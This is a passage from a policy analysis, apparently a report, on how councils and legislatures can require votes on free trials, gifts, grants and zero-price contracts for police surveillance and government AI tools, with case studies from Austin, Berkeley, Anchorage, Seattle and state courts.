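A free trial is a loan, so a rule on "borrowing" covers it and would have kept Denver's police from flying Skydio's drones until the council had voted. The free extension of Denver's Flock contract is a harder case, because the model bill's rule on acquisition applies to "new" technology and those cameras had been up for more than a year. Anchorage Assembly's *AO No. 2026-108* (2026), a draft ordinance in Alaska, would have required a vote of the Assembly, the city's council, for any free trial, demonstration or beta test, and for any renewal or extension of an existing contract, "regardless of dollar value".

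However an ordinance is worded, it does little about an officer who signs up alone for a free account. Alameda's police apparently kept using Clearview during a ban because nobody who could enforce the ban knew they were using it.

For gifts, the timing of the vote matters a great deal. Under the ACLU's wording, Los Angeles police would have needed a vote before they asked their foundation for $2.1 million on December 8, 2025. Austin's resolution requires the vote when a department accepts the money. By then, the police may have tested the products and picked a vendor, as they had in Los Angeles. Austin does at least require staff to give the council the proposed contract and use policy two weeks before the vote. Rules can also fail. Los Angeles already required a vote on gifts as large as the Palantir gift, but ProPublica found no sign of one.

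An early vote is harder to arrange for grants. Oakland's staff told their council about the surveillance center application three days before the federal deadline. The model bill would have required a hearing first, so staff would have had to plan earlier or lose the chance to apply. The ACLU's version gives a council more influence, but Austin's is easier to fit to a grant calendar. The rule on grants might not have applied in Seattle, because the city sought the money to train first responders. The rule on acquisition alone would still have brought the drone before the council.

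Whether an ordinance covers shared access depends on how it words its rules about information and use. New Orleans had no agreement with Project NOLA, so a rule about agreements would not have covered the alerts. A rule about using information from a surveillance tool would have. But New Orleans already had a ban worded much like that, and its police department decided that emailing a photograph to someone with facial recognition was not "use". A council that wants to prevent this argument probably has to say in the ordinance that asking someone else to run a search counts as use.

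The Anchorage draft also covered free software updates, the problem that arose when Flock turned on sharing settings in Mountain View, California. A department that learned of a new sharing or analysis feature would have had to switch it off where possible and tell the Assembly within ten days. Police would also have had to disclose and disable any product features they did not plan to use, and get a vote before turning them on.

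### Which tools count as surveillance

If price doesn't decide what goes to the council, the definition of surveillance technology does. Austin's resolution covers devices and software for monitoring people that collect, keep, process or share information that could be linked to an individual or group. It names plate readers, camera drones, facial recognition and systems that combine data to monitor people in public places. It excludes a long list of items, including ordinary office software, medical equipment, forensic tools for evidence the police already hold, and systems for searching the city's own records. The exclusions don't apply to the tools the resolution names, so police could not avoid a vote by calling facial recognition a forensic tool.

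Some products are hard to classify. Police in Berkeley, California, want "investigative software" that would let officers search dispatch records, crime reports, plate data and drone footage in one place. The platform would record nothing itself and only analyze data the police already have, according to the City of Berkeley's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Submissions for Community Video Streams and Investigative Software* (2026). Berkeley's police submitted it for approval anyway. In Austin, a department could argue that the same product is exempt as a system for searching city records. Critics would reply that it combines data to monitor people, and the resolution doesn't clearly settle the question.

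Private cameras raise a similar problem. Rollingwood, a small Texas city, considered a 2026 ordinance that would apply to systems the city owns, uses or contracts for, but not to privately owned devices such as home cameras, according to the City of Rollingwood. If a shop owner lets police watch her camera live, the ordinance could cover the camera as a system the city uses or exempt it as a privately owned device.

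Most government AI isn't used for surveillance, so it falls outside these laws. The Microsoft Copilot licenses that Los Angeles accepted as a gift would probably count as office software under Austin's definition. An AI tool that sorted applications for housing aid would probably fall outside that definition too, although a mistake could leave a family without a home. These ordinances therefore cover the best-documented part of the problem and leave chatbots, transcription tools and benefits software to the ordinary purchasing rules.

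### From Seattle to Atlanta

Seattle's council passed its first surveillance ordinance in 2013, after the trouble over the police drone and the waterfront cameras, and later replaced it with a stronger one. Oakland passed its ordinance in 2018, after the fight over the Domain Awareness Center. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Adding Chapter 9.64 to the Oakland Municipal Code* (2018) cites the need for public debate "as early as possible" about acquiring such tools, a debate the council had not had in 2010. An early survey in Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, also listed ordinances in San Francisco, Berkeley, Palo Alto, Davis and Santa Clara County in California, and in Nashville, Madison, Yellow Springs in Ohio, and Cambridge and Lawrence in Massachusetts.

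By February 2020 there were 15 such laws, according to *New CCOPS on the Beat*, a report by a law firm and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a group critical of police surveillance. The ACLU of Wisconsin's website now puts the number at 26. At least three more cities have passed surveillance laws since October 2026, which would bring the total to about 29, or 30 if the ACLU's figure leaves out Austin's ordinance of April 2026. This total is rough because the ACLU's figure doesn't separate laws that require a vote from weaker ones. The great majority of American cities have no such law.

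The laws give councils quite different powers.

| Place | What the law gives the council |
|---|---|
| Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley, San Diego | A vote on new tools |
| San Francisco | A vote on new tools, but the police can now use them first |
| Austin | A vote on new tools, with exceptions |
| Anchorage | Yearly reports, and a vote on contracts that materially expand surveillance |
| Atlanta | A public inventory of tools and other oversight |
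| New York | Reports from the police, with no vote |

New York's June 2020 law is the clearest example of disclosure without approval. Lawfare explained that the structure of the city's government lets the council make the police report their surveillance tools but do no more than that. A reporting law might have exposed a free trial or a private gift, which is useful when even the police chief may not know that officers are using a tool. But council members would need another way to stop a tool they disliked, such as cutting the police budget, and that does little to stop a tool the police get for free.

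Atlanta's council passed its ordinance unanimously on December 7, 2026. It requires a public inventory of surveillance technology, according to Toone (2026), *Atlanta City Council passes surveillance oversight ordinance*. Several council members said they still wanted to do more, and some experts thought the law was too weak, according to Abusaid (2026), *City of Atlanta passes surveillance regulation*. Atlanta's police foundation holds the contract for the Flock cameras that the city's police use, so the inventory will be much more useful if it includes the foundation's equipment.

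In October 2026, Pflugerville, near Austin, passed a law covering both AI and surveillance. *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance* (Leh, 2026) described it as a tightening of oversight after the city canceled its Flock contract. Smaller cities have passed surveillance laws too, including Sebastopol, north of San Francisco. Its *Surveillance Technology and Community Safety Ordinance* has an emergency exception and a section against secret contracts.

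### Berkeley's process, step by step

Berkeley's 2026 submissions show what serious approval involves. Besides the investigative software, the police wanted to connect to private security cameras whose owners agreed to share their video. The city would not own these cameras, but its ordinance also covers agreements with outside bodies to use surveillance technology or "the information it provides".

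Before the police can acquire a surveillance tool, they have to write an acquisition report and a use policy, and the council has to accept the report and approve the policy. The report explains how the tool works, where the police would use it, what it would cost, how it might affect civil liberties, what the alternatives are and what happened in other cities. The policy covers twelve subjects, including who can see the data, how long the police keep it and who audits the system. The council votes separately on the money.

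The camera proposal was on the council's agenda for March 24, 2026, and the Berkeley Police Accountability Board, a civilian oversight body, sent council members a review of whether the paperwork complied with the ordinance. On May 7 the council referred the proposal to a committee and told the city manager to open the whole technology package to competing vendors. On June 2 the committee asked for 11 changes and clarifications on the two tools, including removing references to particular vendors from the acquisition report, which had quoted Flock's marketing.

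The police returned to the council on June 30 with stricter rules. Officers could watch a private camera live only during an active incident, and only after entering the incident's number in the system. They would disconnect any camera that its owner had turned toward a private area, and the system would carry no sound. Auditors would check a sample of searches twice a year. The police also said they would treat anything an AI feature produced as a lead that needed independent confirmation.

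Berkeley's staff estimated that the camera connections would cost $65,000 a year and the software $75,000, and noted that vendors sometimes lower or waive these charges when a customer buys other products. In the data that Duchicela and colleagues collected, eight cities had a price threshold for council approval, and a $65,000 contract would fall below it in five of them. If the vendor waived the charge, the contract would fall below the threshold in all eight. Berkeley's ordinance gives the council the same vote at any price.

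The process is slow. By June 30, fourteen weeks after the March meeting, Berkeley's police described the proposal as "several steps removed from any actual procurement". The competitive bidding that the council had asked for had not begun. Part of the fourteen weeks went into rules that the police might have written sooner, but the delay still shows why a free trial is tempting to a police chief.

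### Austin's exceptions

Austin's council had already voted on plate readers, but it had no general rule for surveillance tools until 2026. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council passes TRUST Act to create framework* (2026) reported that the council passed the TRUST resolution unanimously on February 5, the same day that a contested contract for AI security cameras in city parks came off its agenda for a second time. The council passed the ordinance on April 23. City of Austin's *April 23, 2026 Austin City Council Regular Meeting* (2026) records that it applies to every city department, not only the police. Y'ALL, City Hall (2026), a site that tracks the council, gives the vote as 10–0.

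The resolution allowed two important exceptions. One is for emergencies, which don't include general crime reduction. The city manager can authorize a tool in writing without a council-approved use policy, but the department has to stop using it when the emergency ends, delete data it no longer needs and explain its actions to the council within 120 days. The day before the vote on the ordinance, its sponsor, Chito Vela, proposed cutting that deadline to 60 days and extending the notice for new tools from two weeks to four (Vela, in *Item 29*).

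Under these terms, the police could have immediately installed the 50 license plate readers that Flock lent Los Angeles after the Palisades fire, but they would have needed a council vote to keep them after the emergency.

The other exception to the council vote is for tools that pose "no or minimal" risk to privacy and civil liberties. The city manager's office judges the risk in a *privacy impact assessment*, a written study of who could be harmed and how. The resolution lists ten things that weigh against a finding of low risk, such as collecting data on people who aren't suspected of anything, and gives plate readers and drones as examples. That makes it hard to exempt a camera network. A less familiar AI product might be easier to exempt, because the officials who assess the risk work for the same manager as the department that wants the tool.

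Austin has looser rules for tools it already had. Departments whose existing tools affect privacy have 270 days to write a use policy, which the city manager approves instead of the council. If a department misses the deadline, it has to suspend the tool. San Diego's council reviews existing tools as well, after a one-year grace period in which staff had to list everything the city possessed or used and consult the public, according to the City of San Diego. ACLU of Missouri's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance* argues against any exemption for old equipment. Without council review, a tool that arrived as a gift or trial before the law passed may never get a vote.

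### What Anchorage left out

Anchorage's law shows how much a proposal can shrink before it passes. In September 2025 the Assembly approved a five-year contract with Axon for about $11.8 million, which gave police a real-time crime center able to take 750 camera feeds. The draft ordinance of August 2026 noted that the contract papers listed plate readers, drone detection and two unnamed tools "at no additional cost". Members voted on the whole package and probably gave little thought to the free items.

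On November 4, 2026, the Assembly voted 11 to 1 to pass a substitute version written by the mayor and two members. Alaska News' *Anchorage passes surveillance rules, rejects new limits on plate reader searches* (2026) reported that the substitute requires Assembly approval for any contract that would materially expand surveillance capability. The police must have written policies on who can use the tools and how long data are kept, and the city must publish a yearly count of plate reader hits, related arrests and investigations.

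Under that description, a free pilot under a signed contract would need a vote if someone judged the expansion to be material. A donated camera or a free account might not involve a contract at all. The draft explicitly mentioned trials, demonstrations and beta tests, which would have avoided the question. The detailed rules also stay in police policy, which the chief can change without a vote if he tells the Assembly first. A proposal to codify the department's 14-day limit on keeping plate data failed.

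The law is still better than what came before. Hughes (2026) noted in *Anchorage Police Surveillance Tools Get New Oversight Under City Ordinance* that it applies to AI programs and drones as well as plate readers. In practice it is mostly a reporting law with a narrow approval rule.

### Do departments follow these laws?

There is little evidence about compliance, even though the oldest of these laws are more than ten years old. Seattle publishes some of the best evidence. Its privacy office reviews technology that any city department wants to acquire and decides whether the ordinance applies.

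| Period | Requests for review | New surveillance technology needing an impact report | Other surveillance tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 69 | 0 | 2, both exempt |
| April–June 2026 | 105 | 1 | 13, exempt or covered by earlier reports |

Seattle Information Technology's *2025 Fourth Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* and *2026 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026) cover 174 requests, which led to one new impact report. An approval law need not bury a council in paperwork, since nearly everything a city acquires has nothing to do with surveillance. But much depends on the privacy office, which decided that 15 of the 16 surveillance tools needed no new report. Many of those 15 may be minor additions to systems the council has already approved, though a council member would have to look at each decision to be sure.

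These reports also cover only what departments submit. An officer's use of a free account won't appear in them unless somebody in the department asks for a review.

S.T.O.P. thought early compliance efforts seemed to be giving the public more insight into police technology and cities more control over it. But the laws were new then, and the group supports them. Nobody seems to have counted how often councils with approval laws refuse a tool. The known votes are mostly controversial ones that reporters covered, so a refusal rate can't be calculated from them.

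The penalties for breaking these laws are often weak. NACDL found that several places let people sue over violations but only three have a *suppression remedy*, which keeps evidence from an unapproved tool out of court. Suppression is probably the strongest incentive for police to comply, because they want their cases to hold up. Austin's resolution called for a complaints process, discipline for employees, contractual consequences for vendors, and protection for staff who report violations. It left the details to the ordinance and did not mention lawsuits by residents.

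San Francisco's 2019 legislation required the city controller to audit every year whether departments were following their approved policies, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology*. Out-of-state agencies still accessed the city's license plate data on a large scale, because voting for a use policy doesn't enforce it. Berkeley's plan to have auditors check a sample of searches is less dramatic than a ban but more likely to catch such access.

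### A year of use before the vote

A later vote can also weaken an approval law. San Francisco's 2019 law was one of the strongest in the country until voters passed Proposition E in March 2024. As EFF explained, the 2019 law required the police to get the Board of Supervisors' approval before buying and using new surveillance technology. Proposition E lets them use a new tool for up to a year before they have to seek approval of a policy for it.

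This allows the kind of arrangement Denver's mayor made for Flock to be used for every new tool. A year is more than twice as long as Denver's free extension, and it is long enough for a donated system to become part of routine police work before any elected member votes on how officers may use it.

Supporters of Proposition E can fairly say that it has a stronger democratic claim than most practices in this area, because the city's voters approved it. Those voters made a general choice in favor of speed, but it is harder to say they approved any particular tool, since the measure covers products that did not exist when they voted. Donors make the loss of prior approval more serious, because the supervisors' vote on a gift to the police may be the only vote before officers start using what it buys.

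### Police objections, and councils that say yes

Police chiefs object mainly to delay and to rules that don't fit real cases. During Anchorage's debate, members proposed requiring police to have a warrant, probable cause or an emergency before searching plate data. Police chief Sean Case said the rule would have required a warrant in cases such as an FBI investigation of a bomb threat. Keith McCormick, a sponsor of the August draft, answered that a bomb threat would qualify as an emergency. Another member, Erin Baldwin Day, objected that police use these searches to gather the evidence they need for a warrant, so the rule would require "a warrant to get a warrant". The proposal failed 5–7.

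McCormick made the stronger argument about bomb threats, while Baldwin Day's point about investigations that are just starting is serious. But both were arguing about how police use a tool day to day. An approval law can leave that question to a use policy, and it need not slow any search once the council has approved the tool.

Supporters answer the broader complaint by saying, as ACLU of Missouri does, that these laws create a process and don't ban anything. Some accept that the process can be too heavy. The Policing Project, a research center at New York University's law school, wrote its own model law, which simplifies some of the ACLU's requirements so that more places will adopt it (Policing Project's *Authorized Policing Technology (APT) Act*). That seems sensible if the simpler version still requires a vote on free and donated tools. A shorter impact report loses some detail, but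 a law that covers only purchases would miss most of the cases described here.

Councils with these powers often approve the technology. In Austin, a $2 million contract for security trailers around parks came off the agenda twice after public opposition (Thompson, 2026, *North Central Austin Edition*). Police Commander Craig Smith argued that burglaries of parked cars happen so quickly that witnesses rarely see them, and that cameras had helped officers identify suspects (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin City Council removes agenda item to vote on AI security cameras*). On December 3, 2026, seven months after passing its ordinance, the council narrowly approved a contract for mobile park cameras (Shen, 2026, *Austin City Council approves mobile park security camera contract*).

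Around the start of December, four weeks after passing its surveillance rules, Anchorage's Assembly voted 8–3 to spend $50,000 on engineering for police drone pods on fire station roofs. The drones are part of an Axon contract it had approved the year before (Alaska News' *Anchorage Assembly approves $50,000 to engineer police drone pods* (2026)). San Diego's council, which also has an approval law, instead voted to shut off the city's plate readers.

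Seattle has one of the oldest surveillance ordinances. In the fall of 2025, its council voted to expand police cameras into new neighborhoods, including the Capitol Hill nightlife district around Cal Anderson Park, where police had once switched on cameras without telling the council. The new mayor, Katie Wilson, who had run as an opponent of surveillance, paused the expansion while the Policing Project audited how the city governed its cameras and real-time crime center.

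On November 10, 2026, Wilson announced that the expansion would go ahead and that the city planned to adopt many of the auditors' recommendations. *Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that civil rights groups accused her of betraying her campaign promises. The audit did not cover cybersecurity, although Wilson had cited data security as one reason for the pause. It also left out plate readers, which the city had suspended earlier that year to comply with a new state law.

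Opponents of the cameras lost, but they knew which officials had voted for the cameras and could campaign against those officials. New Orleans residents had no such vote to point to when Project NOLA began sending facial recognition alerts to their police.

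## Can rules on gifts, grants and zero-price contracts close it?

Most American cities have no surveillance law, and the laws that exist leave out most government AI. But cities and states have general rules on gifts, grants and contracts, which apply to a donated chatbot in a housing office as well as to a police camera. Some of these rules already cover things that cost the government nothing, and a legislature can often tighten the others by changing a number or a definition.

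### Votes on gifts

In Fresno, California, donations worth more than $25,000 need the council's approval, and each July departments must report the donations they received to the city controller. Under this rule, the police asked the council in September 2024 to accept money for five license plate readers. Macerich, a shopping mall owner, wanted cameras in an area with a lot of organized retail theft. It gave the Fresno Police Chief's Foundation $33,500, enough for two years of Flock subscriptions, according to *Approve acceptance of donated funds from the Fresno Police Chief's Foundation* (Landon, 2024), the deputy police chief's report to the council. The council approved the gift.

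The city, rather than the foundation, was to hold the contract and own the data. This gives Fresno's council more control over its cameras than Atlanta's council has over those its police foundation contracts for. But Landon told the council only that the gift would not affect the city's general fund, and gave no figure for what the cameras would cost after the second year.

Each camera cost $6,700 for the two years. If Macerich had paid for three cameras in one month and two in another, the gifts would have been $20,100 and $13,400, and neither would have needed a vote. Paying for all five one year at a time would also have kept each gift below the threshold, at $16,750. Nobody in Fresno seems to have tried this, and a donor could split a gift innocently, for example by starting with three cameras and adding two later. The July report would eventually list the small gifts, but by then the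 cameras could have been running for months. A city can prevent this by comparing the threshold with the total that a donor gives a department over a year or two.

Gifts of software are harder to value than gifts of cash. Johnson and colleagues mention that Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology free of charge, as a "philanthropic gift". San Francisco requires the Board of Supervisors to approve any gift to the police with a market value above $10,000. Market value is a better test than the price the city pays, which is always zero for a gift. But software like Palantir's has no shelf price, so someone has to estimate its market value, and a department that wanted to avoid a vote could choose a low estimate.

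San Francisco handles these gifts through *accept-and-expend* resolutions, in which one vote lets a department take the money and spend it. The police foundation's $3 million offer in 2026 began with a letter to the police chief listing what the money could pay for. The chief then signed an information form and recommended a draft resolution, which also needed approval from the mayor and the controller. The police commission had to authorize the gift before it went to the supervisors, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors.

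The process involves a lot of signatures, but the form, which dates from 2011, mostly covers accounting. Staff fill in the amount, the source, and any matching funds and indirect costs, and they get a disability access review. The form has no space for what data the equipment will collect or who will pay when the gift runs out. In the field for whether contracts will go out to bid, the police wrote "N/A", although they had not yet chosen what most of the money would buy. The city's surveillance ordinance fills some of these gaps, but not for police drones.

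### Applying for a grant or accepting it

A legislature can vote on a grant before an agency applies or after it wins the award. Before the application, legislators can easily say no because nobody has offered any money yet, but agency staff may not know which product they want, and application deadlines can be short. After the award, legislators can see the amount and often the vendor, but they would have to turn down money that other people already expect.

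Some states have ways to decide on grants quickly. In Utah, the governor and the legislature must both approve large new federal grants, such as those over $1 million, but the governor's office or a legislative committee can approve smaller ones when the legislature isn't in session. North Dakota has an Emergency Commission for grants that arrive between sessions, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How States Are Tackling the Challenges of Managing Federal Funds* (2026). This weakens the argument that legislatures meet too rarely to vote on grants. But Utah's approval rules depend on a grant's size, and San Diego's $418,000 facial recognition grant would have been well below the top tier.

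In December 2023, a $13.3 million grant from the Urban Area Security Initiative, which Boston shares with neighboring cities, failed in Boston's city council on a 6–6 vote with one member absent. Councilor Ruthzee Louijeune wanted more assurance that the grant's surveillance components "would not do more harm than good", particularly in Black and Brown neighborhoods, according to Universal Hub, a Boston news site.

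Critics said the refusal put people in danger. In January, US Representative Jake Auchincloss wrote to Louijeune, by then the council president, that the money was crucial for counterterrorism at a time of rising antisemitism, according to his office's *Mass. Rep. Auchincloss calls out Boston City Council* (2024). Mayor Michelle Wu resubmitted the grant. Late that month, Councilor Ed Flynn warned that cities such as Chelsea and Quincy needed the money immediately, and the council approved it without the usual hearing, according to Universal Hub's *Boston council approves $13.3-million federal security grant*.

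The refusal therefore delayed the grant by several weeks but did not stop it. It also meant the council had no hearing, the obvious place to get the assurances Louijeune had asked for. Part of the trouble was that members could only vote yes or no on the whole amount. A councilor who objected to the surveillance equipment also had to vote against emergency training for nine cities, eight of which had no vote on Boston's council. The same argument came back the next year, in December 2024, when advocates worried about surveillance and deportations asked the council to delay an $11.9 million grant less than 24 hours before the scheduled vote, according to Reynolds, in *Boston City Council*.

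An earlier refusal lasted longer. In 2021 the council rejected grants for the Boston Regional Intelligence Center, a police unit that shares data across the region, because the police would not reconsider their gang database or how they shared its data with outside agencies. Two years later the same money was still available, and the council voted 7–5 against approving $2.55 million of it immediately, according to Universal Hub's *Council rejects immediate bid for federal grant to bolster BPD surveillance center*. Warnings that a council will lose the money unless it votes tonight are therefore sometimes exaggerated, though many grants do have spending deadlines.

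### Who controls federal money in a state?

A more basic problem for state legislatures is that they may not have the power to vote on federal money at all. Federal funds made up 36 percent of state revenue in the 2023 budget year, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. Ballotpedia's *How states provide oversight of federal grants* (2026) counted 17 states that require the legislature or one of its committees to approve federal grants. Another 27 rely on reports, notice or fiscal review, and six give lawmakers no approval role. NCSL, the national association of state legislatures, earlier estimated that about 80 percent of states allow the legislature to appropriate federal funds. The two figures are compatible because a legislature can appropriate a broad sum of expected federal money in its budget without approving any particular grant.

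State courts have reached different answers when governors and legislators disagree about this power. The strongest ruling for legislators is the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Shapp v. Sloan* (1978). For years Pennsylvania's legislature had appropriated nearly all federal money through a general clause in the budget, and it described its control as "minimal". In 1976, when federal funds had reached about a quarter of the state's resources, it overrode the governor's veto to bar the state treasurer from paying out any federal money that lawmakers had not specifically appropriated. The treasurer then refused to pay for the state's special prosecutor, whose office ran on federal law enforcement aid.

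The governor argued that the money belonged to the executive agencies that had received it. The court held instead that it belonged to the state, and that the constitution's ban on paying out money without an appropriation also covered federal funds. The majority reasoned that if the governor were right, a state that got all its money from the federal government would not need a legislature.

The power that lets a legislature refuse to fund facial recognition also lets it refuse to fund people who investigate politicians, and the dissent in the same case shows the danger. The special prosecutor had been investigating official corruption in Philadelphia. After the money stopped, employees worked for two months without pay, active investigations fell from 19 to four, and the office eventually closed.

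The Colorado Supreme Court had reached the opposite conclusion in *Mac Manus v. Love* (1972). The legislature's budget barred agencies from spending federal money beyond the appropriated amount without another appropriation. The court struck down this restriction as an intrusion on the governor's power to administer programs. It noted that such money is often unexpected, or even unknown, when the legislature passes the budget.

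Colorado later retreated from that rule, and in 2004 its court decided to look at each kind of federal money separately. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *State ex rel. Candelaria v. Lujan Grisham* (2023) takes a similar approach. The governor had spent about $600 million of the state's $1.75 billion in federal pandemic aid without an appropriation. The court stopped her from spending the remaining $1.08 billion that way, because Congress had given the state so much choice in how to use it. The court said that when federal conditions specify the use, the governor is only carrying out federal law and doesn't need the legislature's approval.

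The table applies the three rules to two kinds of federal money that could pay for AI.

| Rule | Grant for one specified kind of tool | Broad fund the state can use for many things |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 1978 | Legislature must appropriate | Legislature must appropriate |
| Colorado, 1972 (since abandoned) | Governor decides | Governor decides |
| New Mexico, 2023 | Governor can spend it | Legislature must appropriate |

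FEMA's counter-drone grants are close to the first kind, so under New Mexico's rule a state police force could probably spend one without a vote in the state legislature. The rule therefore gives state lawmakers the least control over the federal money most closely tied to a particular technology. In the rule's defense, Congress has already chosen the kind of equipment, but it has not chosen the company or the data rules.

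Pennsylvania's rule gives lawmakers more power, but they could still miss an AI tool. They appropriate money for programs, so they could vote for "law enforcement improvement" without anyone mentioning a facial recognition company. None of these rules clearly covers software or access provided for free, because the arguments over them concerned only money in the state treasury.

### Rural health money

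The biggest current example is the $50 billion Rural Health Transformation Program, which Congress created in 2025. States are using some of the money to expand AI in rural health care. According to Zionts and Tahir's *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* (2026), several reports have found little evidence that AI improves access to care or patients' health in rural areas, though the technology manager of a small Nebraska hospital said it was already saving clinicians time. GovTech's *Do Alaska Rural Health Transformation Funds Point to AI?* (2026) reports that more than 200 local governments, hospitals and other bodies in Alaska were competing for $272 million, and that a lawmaker there said the program's design "is almost directing us to AI".

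State legislatures' influence over this money has varied widely. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, controls the state's first award of nearly $206 million. In March 2026, lawmakers passed a bill requiring agencies to report to them every quarter and requiring competitive bidding for a statewide health data-sharing system, according to DeSoto County News. Reeves vetoed it, arguing that delays could cost the state up to $1 billion over five years, and lawmakers failed to override him (Dilworth, 2026, *Reeves establishes Mississippi office for Rural Health Transformation Program funds*). Mississippi has to spend the first award by September 2027, so Reeves had a point about the bidding, which could take many months, but quarterly reports were very unlikely to cause a loss that large.

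West Virginia's health department made a similar complaint when the state legislature was slow to authorize almost $200 million. In its *Delay in Authorizing $199 Million Rural Health Transformation Program Risks Federal Funding*, officials said the program was paused and they had to carry out the plan as the federal government had approved it. That sounds like the narrow kind of grant in New Mexico's test, except that the state had proposed the plan itself. A governor who writes a detailed application can turn the state's own choices into federal conditions, so lawmakers have good reason to get involved before the state applies.

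Kansas's *HB 2463*, as introduced, would apply something close to Pennsylvania's rule to this one program by letting the state spend its rural health money only after the legislature appropriated it. Wyoming lawmakers refused a single item, which Boston's councilors could not do. According to KFF Health News, they declined to fund a state insurance plan for medical emergencies but approved other parts of the program, and the health department said it would not proceed with the insurance plan without their authority. Lawmakers could refuse an AI nurse or a diagnostic tool in the same way if the plan listed it separately.

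### Counting what a free tool is worth

One general fix is to apply the approval threshold to a tool's market value instead of its contract price. Free trials would then count under the purchasing rules, but they wouldn't necessarily need council approval. Denver's five free months of Flock were worth about $139,000, far below the city's $500,000 threshold. They would have crossed it only if the city had added their value to the price of the previous contract, which was just under the threshold. Like rules on gifts, a market-value test therefore needs to add deals together.

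Counting the expected lifetime cost would catch more deals. A city could assume five years of use for any subscription, whatever the length of the contract. Denver's one-year, $150,000 Axon deal would then count as $750,000 and need a vote. Sumner's first 12 cameras would count as $206,000 instead of the $50,000 in the grant. A council that accepts a gift or grant would also learn roughly what it might have to pay later. The estimate can be wrong, but without one, a city in effect assumes that the tool will cost nothing after the first year.

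Price would remain a poor measure of risk under either change. A 30-day Clearview account for one detective might be valued at very little under any method, yet it could search billions of faces.

### Reviewing AI at any price

Some cities no longer rely on price to decide which tools to review. Three of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had set up a separate AI review, run by information technology staff. An employee who wants an AI tool fills out a form or opens a support ticket, and trained reviewers assess the risks before the city acquires it. For a high-risk tool, they can require written rules on its use, public reports or regular monitoring. This review can cover free tools, which would normally skip the procurement office.

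How many free tools the reviewers see depends on how the city buys things. One city built the review into an online purchasing system that all its departments already used, and an employee there was "pretty confident" that it would catch any AI. But most of the cities were less centralized, and their technology staff got involved only after a formal request for bids had begun. A department that can get software without telling the technology office can also skip the AI review, as the police could in one of the cities.

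These reviews also don't give the legislature a vote. City employees assess the tool and decide what safeguards it needs, and a council member may never hear about it. A council could change that by requiring reviewers to publish a list of everything they approve and to send high-risk tools to the council. Members would then vote only on the few tools that the technology staff referred to them.

The reach of these rules also depends on how they define AI. Johnson and colleagues defined it broadly as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. That would include facial recognition and software that ranks applications for housing aid, but also spam filters. A narrower definition would save work, but it would give vendors a reason to describe their products as something other than AI.

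### Pilots that end on their own

A legislature can also put an end date on every free trial, after which the agency must stop using the tool unless the legislature votes to continue. Under such a rule, the Los Angeles police would have needed a vote to keep Flock's loaned cameras past the planned six months.

The rule would also require a program's supporters, rather than its opponents, to win a majority. If Axon's streetlight pilot in Los Angeles had needed a council majority to continue, the nine members who voted against it could have ended it when the free period ran out.

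Idaho does something similar with one-time federal money. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, a state agency that applies for it has to submit a letter explaining how it will end the work when the funds run out, and the state may refuse to approve a grant if the plan depends on state money. A police department could write the same kind of letter before a drone trial, covering who removes the equipment, what happens to the recordings and what the department will do without the drones. Writing the letter at the start is useful because nobody depends on the drones yet.

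An expiry rule is easy to get around. The mayor and the vendor could agree on a second free period, or the city could switch to another company's cameras and call it a new pilot. The rule therefore has to limit the total time a department can use a kind of tool without a vote, whichever company supplies it. The vendor also has to agree to turn the system off when that time runs out, since companies have kept equipment running for departments that had stopped paying. The police may lose a useful tool for a few weeks while they wait for the council to vote, so the council should schedule the vote before the trial starts.

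### An auditor who can refuse

Denver's auditor refused to sign the free Flock contract, but the cameras kept running because the mayor's office said the contract didn't need his signature. Pennsylvania's treasurer was more effective because she controlled payments to a special prosecutor's staff, who couldn't work unpaid forever. A vendor can provide a tool for free, at least for a while, so giving an auditor more power over payments would do almost nothing about free tools. The law would have to make a contract at any price, including zero, ineffective until the auditor signs it, and bar the agency from using the tool before then.

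It is harder to say how much an auditor should be able to refuse. Denver's auditor had a sensible worry about legal liability, but a mayor could fairly answer that the auditor was making policy on policing, which is the job of the mayor and the council. For most of these cases, it would be enough to let the auditor reject a contract if the council had not held a legally required vote, or if someone had split the deal to avoid one. The council would still decide whether to approve the deal.

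### What the extra steps cost

Small governments have the least staff time to spare for following these rules. Tracy Gruber, who runs Utah's health department, told Pew Charitable Trusts that many of her staff are needed just to handle federal grants, from applications to reporting. A new form for each free tool would add to that work, and a town that can't spare anyone to fill it out may go without the tool.

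The bigger risk is delaying tools that would do no harm. One official told Johnson and colleagues about a generative AI pilot that cost the city $5. If a council had to vote on every experiment of that size, members would soon pass them in batches without reading them, and could approve the one tool that deserved debate along with the rest. Slow reviews also give employees a reason to use free tools without telling anyone, and councils find that kind of adoption hardest to control.

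Sorting the tools first should keep both problems manageable. Seattle's privacy office already sorts requests this way, and very few lead to a new surveillance impact report. Seattle's law covers only surveillance, so a review of all AI would probably find more tools that need attention, such as software that decides who gets benefits. Even so, if every tool needed a short form and only those that identify people, track them or affect their rights needed a council vote, most chatbots and transcription tools would wait days instead of months.

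## Can funders require local approval through grant conditions?

Cities and states have to pass rules on gifts and zero-price contracts one at a time, but a funder can set a rule for all its recipients at once. A *grant condition* is a requirement for receiving or keeping grant money. Congress could, for instance, let police spend federal money on license plate readers only after their city council had approved the readers. Federal agencies already attach dozens of conditions to police grants. In 2025 and 2026 they also used conditions to press states and cities to help with immigration enforcement, so funders can use conditions to override a council's decision as well as to protect it.

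### How a condition reaches a police department

Congress created Byrne JAG, the Justice Department's main grant program for local police, through a law that sets what the money can pay for and gives recipients a few duties. The Bureau of Justice Assistance (BJA), which runs the program, then tells applicants what it expects. In March 2026, the bureau offered local governments about $96 million in an estimated 1,230 awards through its *BJA FY25 Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant (JAG) Program* (2026).

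The law already requires that a city's governing body have a chance to review the application and that the public have a chance to comment. The mayor or another chief executive must certify that both happened. BJA will still approve the grant if the certificate is late, but the city can't use the money until it sends one.

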